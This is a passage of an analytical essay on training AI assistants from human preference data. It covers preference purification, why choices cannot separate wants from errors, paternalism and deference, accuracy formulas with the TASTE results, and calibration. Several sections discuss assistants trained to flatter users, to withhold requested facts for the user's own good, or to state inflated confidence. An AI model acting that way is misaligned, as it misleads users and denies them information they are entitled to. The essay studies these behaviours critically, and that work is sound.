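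Infante and colleagues criticise preference purification, a method meant for professionals such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers as a guide. The method fits a model of choice that includes known biases, such as giving some probabilities too much weight, then sets the bias terms to their "correct" values and treats the result as what the patient prefers. Developers already do much the same when they estimate how much raters reward length, set that term to zero and keep the rest. Infante and colleagues object that people who hear that a prize has a 1% chance, and then choose as if the chance were larger, do not believe it is larger, though they behave as if they had made that error. Likewise, raters who choose as if length were worth points need not believe anything false about it.

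Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest description, in which the economist adjusts messy data to fit a useful model without claiming to have uncovered anyone's hidden wishes. Under that description, a developer who removes the length term is responsible for the decision and cannot attribute it to the raters.

They also accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, it is fair to call choosing the more expensive one a mistake, because the options can be ranked objectively and customers presumably want to pay less. Judging the distance to the Moon is more like choosing an energy supplier than choosing a cake, because it has a correct answer. Their critique therefore mostly doesn't apply to correcting factual judgements. It applies most strongly to corrections of length, tone and warmth, where a developer might be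 tempted to say that raters would agree if they thought harder.

### Defences of purification

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended purification. He understands a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant, which makes it more like a judgement than a feeling and therefore open to error. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questions what he identifies as the three main criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying purified preferences. He doesn't think purification requires an agent inside Joe. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman thinks these facts about the ordinary Joe are enough to show that he prefers fruit.

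In their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add detail to Joe's story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks a person can be too much a slave to past resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror. But if he had left his money at home and had to settle for fruit, he might equally have regretted that while hungry in the cafeteria. Hausman's argument works only if Joe's view at the mirror reflects his preferences as a whole. Asking Joe which of the two is his true self would not help if his answer also depends on where he is. The same difficulty arises with a user who enjoys a flattering reply at night and winces at it the next morning.

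Regret is still evidence, and it seems stronger when it is lasting and one-sided. If Joe regrets every cake and never regrets a piece of fruit, that supports Hausman's view much better than if he regrets whatever he did last. Infante and colleagues show that the second pattern is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how common it is among users.

Another defence of purification relies on coherence and makes no psychological claim about a reasoning machine inside Joe. Structural rationality, which the philosopher John Broome has worked out in detail, concerns whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they arose. Someone who intends to stay healthy and believes this requires choosing the fruit, but intends to take the cake, is incoherent. A defender of purification can define Joe's purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were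 coherent and otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones.

However, there may be more than one way to make a person's preferences coherent. Joe could give up the cake or give up the intention to stay healthy. A rater who wants the accurate answer, believes that the short one is accurate and picks the long one could change the pick or stop caring about accuracy. To choose between such repairs, the defender of purification can treat coherent preferences as good but fallible evidence of what benefits a person, and break ties with widely shared beliefs, such as the belief that health usually benefits people. A developer could similarly say that true beliefs usually benefit people. This is plausible, but it relies on an outside view of what is good for people, which purification seemed to make unnecessary.

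A rater's attitudes can also be coherent when they rest on a false belief, as when a rater who wants accuracy picks the detailed paragraph because they think detail guarantees accuracy. The defence must therefore separately require that preferences rest on the relevant facts, which brings back the test of whether they would survive better information.

Thoma offers developers a way to proceed without finding a complete hidden ranking. She accepts much of the critique of the inner agent, and defends a rule from Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel. Under this rule, the economist discards choices that clearly rest on a mistake, then counts one option as better than another only if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with the context without a mistake to explain it, the person's desires are too imprecise to rank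 the two options, and the economist should leave them unranked.

To apply this to preference data, a developer would repeat comparisons while changing the order, the time of day and the wording of the instructions. If raters kept choosing the short answer, the developer would have a preference to respect. If their choices flipped, training towards either answer would not go against a settled preference, and the developer would have to justify its decision on other grounds. Because raters are noisy, "never" would have to become "rarely", and the developer would have to decide how rarely. Many pairs might also end up unranked, especially on matters of style.

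### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from errors

All of these proposals assume that someone can tell a mistaken choice from an accurate expression of an unusual want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot show the difference. They describe a person by two parts: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. Together these produce the behaviour, π:

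p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour, π, and tries to infer the person's wants, R, and the planner, p, that turns those wants into behaviour. But any behaviour is compatible with any wants, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Take a rater who always picks the longer answer. Each row of this table explains every choice the rater makes.

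| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What an assistant should write |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what they want most | The longer answer |
| Accurate answers | Treats length as a sign of accuracy | The accurate answer, whatever its length |
| Short answers | Picks what they want least | The shorter answer |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit | Either |

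More data of the same kind won't help, because all four rows will always predict the same picks. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, won't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wants together. The row about accuracy, which many people would find most natural, needs extra detail about how strongly length suggests accuracy to this rater, and on which subjects. The first and last rows need almost nothing beyond the behaviour itself. The row about short answers is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the wants and the way of choosing. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that natural explanations are more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

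The result also applies when we test raters by telling them the missing fact. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including what a rater would pick after hearing the fact. A rater who switches to the accurate answer might want accuracy and choose well or, in principle, want inaccuracy and choose badly every time. Observation alone does not exclude the second explanation, though nobody would take it seriously. We exclude it by assuming that people who know more tend to choose closer to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a normative assumption, and they think people share many of them, since we often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

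The assumption a developer picks also affects how much interference seems justified. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that served people's inferred wants and modeled them as irrational would have reason to take decisions away from them. Their formalism has no term for mental integrity or self-determination to weigh against this. A developer who is too quick to assume that raters use length as a cue for quality will mistake many ordinary tastes for errors.

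Looking at how people decide can narrow down which preferences might explain a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet against Bob at poker. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that his cards are better. She would make the same call in either case, though the two wants are opposites. If Alice were a program, we might be able to tell from her code whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

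Researchers can study why raters prefer an answer by asking for their reasons and observing how they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded whether raters picked an answer as more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or for some other reason. "More concise" is close to a want and "more accurate" is a judgement, but neither label shows whether the rater checked a fact or relied on a cue. Raters who gave the same reason seemed somewhat more likely to agree on the answer, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Stated reasons can also be wrong, and what people say they value may differ from what they pick.

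Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. A rater with a minute per comparison may use length as a shortcut because checking every claim would take ten minutes. On this view, choices made after longer thought should count for more, and a person's preferences depend on how they would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. This assumption rules out a rater who always picks what they want least. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice.

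The reading data complicate the rule about longer thought. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. Extra time can mean care or indecision, so a developer who weighted choices by time spent would give extra weight to both. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that even a slightly wrong assumption about how behaviour reflects what people want can make inferences about those wants very unreliable.

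The problem is easier when we already know what a person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which finds the same lack of a unique answer in economics and machine learning, gives the example of a server who is trying to win a game. If researchers can assume that aim, the server's choices help reveal what the server believes. A developer could do something similar by giving raters questions with checkable answers and paying them for each correct answer they pick. If the raters still favoured the longer answer when it was wrong, that would be good evidence that they took length as a sign of accuracy. It would not show what length they prefer when they aren't paid to be right.

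## Paternalism and the case for deference

Even when a developer is sure that raters chose an answer by mistake, it may have no right to correct them. People make poor choices about food, money and marriage, and others mostly don't interfere. Deference means acting on another person's judgement or choice instead of one's own, and its defenders want models to show users the same restraint. They call the alternative paternalism, but whether that word fits depends on what the model does instead of giving the preferred answer.

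Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café and asks an assistant what it thinks. In one answer, the assistant calls the plan exciting and suggests some names for the café. In another, it calculates from the user's figures that the café must sell 400 coffees a day to cover rent and wages, and adds that this is a lot for a side street. Raters prefer the first answer, but the developer trains the model to give the second.

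### Dworkin's three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that X treats Y paternalistically, by doing something or leaving it undone, when all of these hold:

1. What X does or omits interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. Y has not consented.
3. X's only reason is the belief that it will make Y better off, or will serve Y's interests, values or good in some other way.

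When a developer overrides a contractor's rating, any paternalism is towards the user who gets the answer, not the contractor. A contractor who picked a cheerful answer loses no freedom when the developer ignores that choice, and the developer isn't acting for the contractor's good. Overriding the rating may still be a mistake about what users want.

For that user, the first condition is the hardest to meet. Dworkin's clear cases of interference are threats of force, lies, withholding information that the person has a right to, and imposing requirements. The calculation about 400 coffees does none of these things. The user can still sign the lease, and has more information when deciding. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill objected to compelling people for their own good but allowed others to reason with them, plead with them or persuade them. Cholbi (2016) takes up that contrast in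 *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* and argues that rational persuasion is not paternalistic.

One of Dworkin's harder cases suggests that the user was not entitled to the encouragement. A father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, to use in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty. Users have even less of a claim to be told that their plan is exciting.

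Withholding information is different. Suppose the user's town offers cheap loans to new businesses, and the developer has trained the model not to mention them because people with this sort of plan tend to borrow too much. The user loses an option without knowing it, and the omission is meant for their own good. Whether they had a right to the information is a moral question, as Dworkin accepts, so people who disagree about it will also disagree about whether the omission is paternalistic. The user's claim to the information seems strongest if they asked how to fund the café.

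The user may also ask, "Should I sign the lease, yes or no?" If the model has too little information to judge, saying so withholds nothing. But suppose the figures show a loss in almost any month, and the model still replies that only the user can decide, because its developer wants people to think for themselves. That reply withholds a requested assessment for the user's own good, even though it sounds respectful. If users are entitled to such an assessment, the reply meets all three conditions.

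Matching a preference can be paternalistic too. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include a teacher who is less than honest with a student who has little philosophical ability, and a doctor who falsely tells a widow that her husband died instantly. A developer that trains a model to call weak plans exciting to spare users' feelings also misleads them for their own good. Users who enjoy the praise have not consented to being misled, since most enjoy it because they believe it.

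Dworkin's second condition covers people who have neither agreed nor objected, perhaps because they don't know what is happening. The user who never hears about the loans is in that position. A user who asked for an opinion has agreed to hear one, even if they dislike it afterwards. But if they had written, "I've signed the lease, so please don't tell me the odds," a frank answer would impose information they had refused. A developer's published rules might secure some consent in advance from users who read them.

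### Whose good the override serves

The third condition excludes many overrides that look paternalistic. If the user wants a menu without the allergy warnings because they look untidy, and the model puts them back in, it protects the customers. They haven't agreed to the risk, so the justification is preventing harm to others. A refusal meant to protect the developer from a lawsuit isn't paternalistic either, although the developer may describe it as concern for users. Refusing to write degrading jokes isn't paternalistic if the developer objects to the jokes themselves, but it would be what Dworkin calls moral paternalism if the aim were to keep the user from becoming a worse person.

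A rule can be paternalistic even if it restricts one group to protect another. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes. The ban restrains manufacturers, but smokers who know the risks have accepted them, so its purpose is to protect smokers from their own choice. Similarly, a developer might forbid businesses to build a flattering companion on its model. If the companion's users know it flatters everyone and want it anyway, the developer is restraining the businesses to protect users from what they want.

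Developers also have mixed motives. They may train for accuracy because it helps users, because errors embarrass the company, and because they don't want to publish falsehoods. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strong. Few of a company's decisions will count as paternalistic if the word stays, but many more will if the user's good need only be one motive. The first two conditions would then have to distinguish a frank answer from a concealed loan.

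### Correcting means and leaving ends alone

Soft paternalism, which is easier to justify than some other kinds, allows interference only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In an example from Mill, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

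Force is acceptable in the bridge example because nobody can talk to the man. An assistant can nearly always talk to the user, so soft paternalism rarely justifies more than informing them. The model could give the figure of 400 coffees, check that the user understands it, and then help with the lease. A hard paternalist might want the model to refuse.

Weak paternalism permits interfering with the means people choose if those means are likely to defeat their own ends. Strong paternalism also permits interfering with mistaken ends. In Dworkin's example, a man is about to jump out of a window. Weak paternalism permits restraining him if he believes he will float gently down, but only strong paternalism permits it if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

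This gives developers a fairly clear rule, that a model should correct mistakes about means and leave ends alone. If the café owner wants to make a living and has left wages out of the sums, the model should point that out. If they have always wanted a café and would happily lose money on it, the number of coffees is still useful information, but the model shouldn't try to talk them out of the café.

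The two distinctions lead to different conclusions about a user who understands the figure, wants a profit and goes ahead out of sheer optimism. A weak paternalist could still step in because going ahead will probably defeat the user's own goal, but a soft paternalist couldn't because the choice is informed and voluntary.

The weak paternalist's rule is harder to apply when ends conflict. If the user wants both the café and a comfortable retirement, spending the pension is a good means to one and a bad means to the other, and how to trade them off is a question about ends. When a model has only one message to go on, that message may not mention retirement. The model can respond with a clarifying question, which takes the user a few seconds to answer and doesn't interfere with their choice.

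Another distinction is where the standard for judging someone mistaken comes from. In Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism*, paternalism is external when the standard comes entirely from outside the person. For example, a doctor gives blood during an operation to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it on religious grounds, because society at large thinks such beliefs mistaken. Paternalism is internal when the standard comes from the person's own values. A few days after a riding accident paralyses him from the neck down, Mr R. asks, with full capacity to decide, to have his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request appeals to values Mr R. has long lived by.

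Ben-Moshe's internal standard is the judgment a person would make as their "true" self, which is usually inferred from their past, or as their "ideal" self, which has more imagination or more coherent values. He thinks paternalism based on this standard is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. He also distinguishes cases where the person could come to recognise the standard through deliberation from cases where they could not, or would need some kind of conversion.

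Mr R.'s request concerns an end rather than a means, so a weak paternalist would have to respect it, while an internal paternalist might not. But people who say they would never want to die know less about paralysis than someone who is paralysed. The intern can't easily tell whether the trauma has distorted Mr R.'s values or he has learned something, much as an economist can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the mistake.

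An assistant with a memory of earlier conversations could face a milder version of this. Suppose the café owner wrote last year, "Whatever happens, don't let me touch the pension," and now asks how to cash it in. Reminding them of the message appeals to their own standard and leaves them free to say things have changed. Refusing to explain how pensions work would be internal paternalism, because the assistant would be treating a single old message as evidence of the owner's true self.

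A softer approach is to steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, and its usual tool is the nudge, such as putting healthy food at eye level or enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They argue that dishes have to be arranged somehow, and any arrangement will make some choices more likely. A model also has to put the facts in some order, and mentioning the 400 coffees in the first sentence will probably sway the user more than mentioning them in the last. The need to choose an order doesn't justify every order. As Dworkin describes the view, a nudge should lead people towards their own goals, which amounts to the weak paternalist's rule of interfering only with means.

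### Interfering for the sake of true beliefs

An override often aims to improve the user's beliefs, regardless of what the user then does. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, to give them better beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman started the discussion in 1991. In the standard example, a judge withholds relevant evidence that jurors are likely to weigh badly, so that they are more likely to reach the right verdict. Goldman saw similar practices in school curricula, which don't give drug dealers equal time in health class, and in rules against deceptive advertising.

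A developer could use the same reasoning. Suppose the café owner asks how often new cafés succeed, and the model's answer could include the story of a barista who became a millionaire. The story is true and slightly relevant, but the owner may give one vivid success more weight than the failure rate. Leaving out the story might bring the owner's estimate closer to the truth.

Any answer leaves out most of what could be said, however, and most omissions don't interfere with anyone's inquiry. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, therefore favours a definition that requires the interference to be intentional and significant. She also extends Goldman's idea beyond withholding evidence to include interfering with an inquiry by giving unwanted information, choosing the order of the evidence, or teaching someone to weigh it differently. A teacher who praises simple theories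 and never mentions explanatory power can steer a class towards the simpler of two theories without hiding any facts about either.

If paternalism must be intentional, it is hard to say whether a trained model's behavior counts as paternalistic. A model may omit discouraging facts because answers without them scored well in training, though nobody at the company wanted that. Jackson thinks unintentional paternalism is impossible, so to call the omission paternalistic, she would have to find the intention in some decision by the developer. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit by accident or through ignorance. On his account, a developer that never meant to manage its users' beliefs might still treat them paternalistically.

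The fullest defence of the practice is Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism*. He argues that people are biased and overconfident, so those who most need help with their reasoning are unlikely to ask for it, and optional help will often fail. He holds that interference is justified if the evidence indicates that it will improve the beliefs of everyone it affects, and if the epistemic reasons align with the other reasons that bear on the case, for example because both permit the interference.

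The requirement to benefit everyone is hard to meet for a model with millions of users. Leaving out the story of the millionaire barista may help readers who would have overestimated their own chances, but others would have rightly given it little weight and still learned something from how she did it. A developer that trains a model to omit such stories makes that choice for everyone who asks, whereas a judge who excludes evidence makes it for twelve jurors in one trial.

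In a 2018 paper, Emma Bullock doubts that epistemic paternalism can be defended as a practice separate from ordinary paternalism. If better beliefs matter because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with someone who doesn't want them. One of her cases is a patient who chooses not to know about their medical condition. Telling the patient would improve their beliefs, but few people think that alone justifies doing so.

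Jackson criticises both Bullock and Ahlstrom-Vij for defining epistemic paternalism by a failure to consult people. She thinks the definition should require a lack of consent instead, because someone could ask a patient whether they want to be told something, hear a refusal and tell them anyway. She also doubts that motives are often purely epistemic. A judge, for example, wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and would probably care less about jurors having true beliefs if false ones led to better verdicts.

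Her point about motives weakens the comparison between the judge and an assistant. A judge who withholds evidence from jurors does so mainly to protect the defendant, not the jurors, so the standard example may not be paternalism under Dworkin's third condition. When a user asks about their own café, there is usually no third party to protect, and a developer that withholds evidence has to justify it by the user's own good.

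### The insult to a person's judgement

Some philosophers object to paternalism even when it works. Seana Shiffrin, whom Cholbi quotes, calls it an "intrusion into and insult to" a person's range of agency. The paternalist substitutes their own judgement for the other person's on a matter that is the other person's to decide, which requires thinking their own judgement better. For Cholbi, the intrusion is the basic wrong and the insult follows from it. The paternalist need only think the other person less competent on that matter, not childish.

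Suppose someone with a new cancer diagnosis asks a model for the five-year survival rate at their stage. The model has the figure, but its developer has trained it to reply that every case is different, because some people find the number devastating. The user may want it to decide whether to stop work or take a trip. Without the figure, they go on reasoning as they would have if they hadn't asked, but Cholbi argues that withholding information still counts as interfering with someone's thinking, because the paternalist compares what the person would do with and without the information and regulates their choice accordingly.

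A doctor who withholds the figure has at least met the patient, but a developer who trains a model to withhold it makes that choice for everyone who asks, including nurses, statisticians and people who have already read worse. A better reply would ask whether the user wants the number, or give it and explain what it leaves out, such as newer treatments. Such frankness assumes that the user can cope with the answer, so it is not insulting in the way that flattery and silence can be.

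Cholbi doesn't think the objection is always decisive. He weighs an act's benefit against how deeply it intrudes on a person's rational powers. These are, roughly, the abilities to see what is worth pursuing (which he calls recognition), to choose among such ends (discrimination), and to take the means to them (satisfaction). Interfering with the means is usually less serious than interfering with the ends. For example, someone who encourages a friend's frugality by asking for no birthday presents intrudes less than someone who secretly disables the advertisements on the friend's computer.

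If the person asking about survival seems to be in a suicidal crisis, withholding the answer may have a very large benefit and require only a short delay. Dworkin notes that people who know they are prone to depression might agree in advance to brief interventions of this kind. That supports pausing in a crisis, but not withholding the answer from everyone with a diagnosis.

Cholbi also argues that respect requires some deference to people who use their judgement badly, so the objection doesn't depend on the user being right. Mill gave a related reason when he wrote that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own. A developer who cares mainly about outcomes may find this unpersuasive but should accept another case for deference.

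### Who is more likely to be right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. The model picks the right one with probability m and the person with probability h, and their errors are independent. They disagree either because the model is right and the person wrong, which has probability m(1 − h), or because the person is right and the model wrong, which has probability h(1 − m). So

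P(model right, given disagreement) = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If the model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the person is right on 70%, and their errors are independent, the probability that only the model is right is 0.285 and the probability that only the person is right is 0.035. The model is therefore right in 89% of disagreements. Dividing the model's odds of being right, 19 to 1, by the person's, 7 to 3, gives the same result as odds of about 8 to 1.

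| Model's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 89% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 31% |
| 80% | 98% | 8% |

The last row might describe a question about what the person enjoys. Even a model that guesses people's tastes correctly 80% of the time should almost always defer on such questions, because people know their own tastes much better. In the café example, the model may be better at adding up wages, and the user better at knowing whether they would mind getting up at five. People tend to be more reliable about their ends than about the means, which gives the weak paternalist's rule a second justification.

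Being more likely to be right than the rater may not be enough to justify an override. If a developer thinks a wrong override is three times as bad as matching a mistaken preference, the model should override only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. To reach that threshold when it disagrees with a person who is right 70% of the time, the model would need to be 87.5% accurate, assuming there are two possible answers and their errors are independent.

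A developer also has to choose a policy before seeing the cases. Dworkin describes an argument that applies here: if paternalism usually does more harm than good, and nobody can identify the exceptions in advance, it is better to rule out paternalism entirely. The argument is weak for arithmetic, where a checker can identify the exceptions, and stronger for advice about how to live.

### A test on research proposals

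Accuracy is hard to measure when experts themselves disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

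The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher who, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion, and these matched the correct answer 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort setting and 48% at a low setting. The other models did not clearly beat guessing.

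With 60% for Fable 5 and 77% for people, the formula gives a 31% chance that Fable 5 matches the label when it disagrees with another researcher, so the researcher is more than twice as likely to match it. The exact figure is uncertain, but all the estimates favour deference. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, and without those pairs Fable 5 scores 62% and people about 70%, which gives 41%. A different measure of human agreement, based on only 50 pairs, gives 83% for people, which would lower the result to about 24%.

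The model's prediction counts as "right" here if it matches one researcher's preference. In 17% of the researchers' initial disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is closer to a difference in ends.

The human figure also comes from people working under favourable conditions. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the models could not discuss their judgements, and one of the researchers accepted that a fairer comparison would be with pairs of people after discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Ordinary preference data often come from raters who work alone, so 77% is probably too high for them.

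Results can look very different when models are scored on the outcomes of experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks, for which the model designed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that a developer can't infer poor judgement in general from a model's failure to predict experts' preferences. It doesn't show that the safety researchers were wrong, because the tasks and models differ from those in TASTE.

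### When the model learned from the same raters

The formula assumes that the model and the person make independent errors. A model trained on raters' choices is unlikely to meet that assumption, because it learns their mistakes along with their knowledge. If raters take detail as a sign of accuracy, the model will tend to favour the detailed answer on the same questions as they do.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the more detailed answer is right on 75 and wrong on 25. Raters pick it 90% of the time in both cases, so they are right 70% of the time overall. A model that has learned to follow the majority always picks the more detailed answer, so it is right 75% of the time.

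With those accuracies, the formula predicts that the model will be right in 56% of disagreements. It is actually right in 75% of them, because most disagreements come from raters making mistakes on the easier questions. But on the 25 misleading questions, the model is wrong in every disagreement, because the only raters who disagree with it are those who weren't misled by the detail. Overriding those raters would remove the correct answers from the data.

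Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the model and the rater are right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 12% of the cases where they agree. In this example the figure is 25%, and a developer who looks only at disagreements will never find those errors.

TASTE allows a rough check for shared errors. Most of the other researchers' scores supported the label on 63 pairs, and Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of these. Most of their scores contradicted the label on 16 other pairs, and Fable 5 matched it on 56% of those. These figures imply that the model is right in about 28% of disagreements, close to the formula's 31%. There is little sign of shared errors here, though 16 pairs are too few to rule them out.

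Accuracy also varied with the type of pair. When the two proposals answered different research questions and the model could see the questions, Fable 5 matched the label 69% of the time and people 76%, so the formula gives 41%. When both answered the same question, the figures were 31% and 82%, so the formula gives 9%. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. The 9% is very uncertain because there were only 18 same-question pairs, but a developer who relied on the overall 31% would miss the difference. To decide when to override raters, the developer would need separate accuracy figures for each kind of question, measured where possible against answers that don't come from the raters.

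## Confidence

Suppose a walker asks an assistant whether the last bus back to town still runs on Sundays. The assistant learned from an old timetable, and its answers to questions like this are right 70% of the time. It can reply "Yes, I'm 70% sure" or "Yes, I'm 95% sure." A rater who prefers confident answers will choose the second reply, although the first more accurately tells the walker how far to trust the answer.

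### What overconfidence costs

Speakers are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because the answer is either right or wrong, and both outcomes are compatible with 70% confidence.

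Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Saying 70% costs 0.3² = 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is wrong. The expected squared errors of the two replies are

saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

saying 95%: 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27

More generally, if an answer is right with probability q and the speaker says p, then

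expected squared error = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term reflects how unreliable the answer is, and wording cannot reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than q, so exaggerating never lowers the expected error. Saying 45% would give the same expected error as saying 95%, 0.27.

Overstated confidence can cost the walker money. Suppose the walker would pay $5 to avoid phoning the bus company, and a taxi home costs $80. A walker told that the answer is 95% likely to be right expects to lose only $4 on average by not phoning, and sensibly doesn't phone. But the true probability is 70%, which makes the expected loss $24, and a walker told 70% would phone.

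Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose half of a model's answers about buses come from current timetables and are right 90% of the time, while the other half come from old ones and are right 50% of the time. If the model assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check. If it assigns 90% to the first half and 50% to the second, it is still calibrated, and its expected squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

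### Why comparisons favour the surer reply

Raters can reward overconfidence even if they don't like it. Suppose one reply gives a 95% chance that a bus will run, another gives 70%, and a rater with the current timetable always picks the reply with the smaller squared error. If the bus runs, the rater picks the 95% reply. If it doesn't, the rater picks the 70% reply, which has an error of 0.49 against 0.90. The model's answers to such questions are right 70% of the time, so the rater picks the overconfident reply in 70% of comparisons. By the same reasoning, the rater would usually pick 99% over 95%, and 100% over 99%.

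Overconfidence often helps slightly and occasionally does serious harm, but a comparison gives both the same weight. Telling raters the missing fact works well for the distance to the Moon but doesn't help here. A developer could instead train on squared error, using questions with known answers. That would override most of this rater's individual choices, but the rater would probably approve after seeing the totals.

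Most raters don't have the facts they would need to check an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) used language models to write answers that varied in how assertive they were. An assertive tone led annotators to perceive fewer factual errors than the answers contained. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model disproportionately more assertive.

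*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same preference in four public preference datasets. Hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so raters chose hedged answers about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones, so raters chose emphatic answers about 48% of the time. The raters slightly disfavored hedging and showed no preference for emphatic certainty.

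Even the small dislike of hedging might be a reasonable response to quality. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who preferred right answers to wrong ones, and chose at random when both or neither were right, would pick the hedged answer only about 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the preference datasets contain different questions, but a 47% win rate is only weak evidence that raters objected to the hedging itself.

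Training can still turn a small preference against hedging into a large drop in hedged answers. Under the formula for the last stage of training, with β = 0.1, a 47% win rate for hedged answers cuts their share from 50% to 24%, and reward models often add a further penalty. Zhou and colleagues found that the older GPT-3 and Llama-2 models used hedges more often than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback, and emphatic phrases more often afterwards.

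### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

Psychologists were studying the appeal of confident advisers long before AI assistants existed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and their answers suggested that this was because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge.

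Price and Stone call the preference for confident people the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that the heuristic has a sensible basis, since people are confident when they know they are right. On this account, people use confidence as a cue to knowledge, which is what they want, so their preference for it should weaken once they have a better guide to who knows what.

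Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this by asking people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight after each. They later rated the adviser's credibility, with these average scores:

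| Adviser | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

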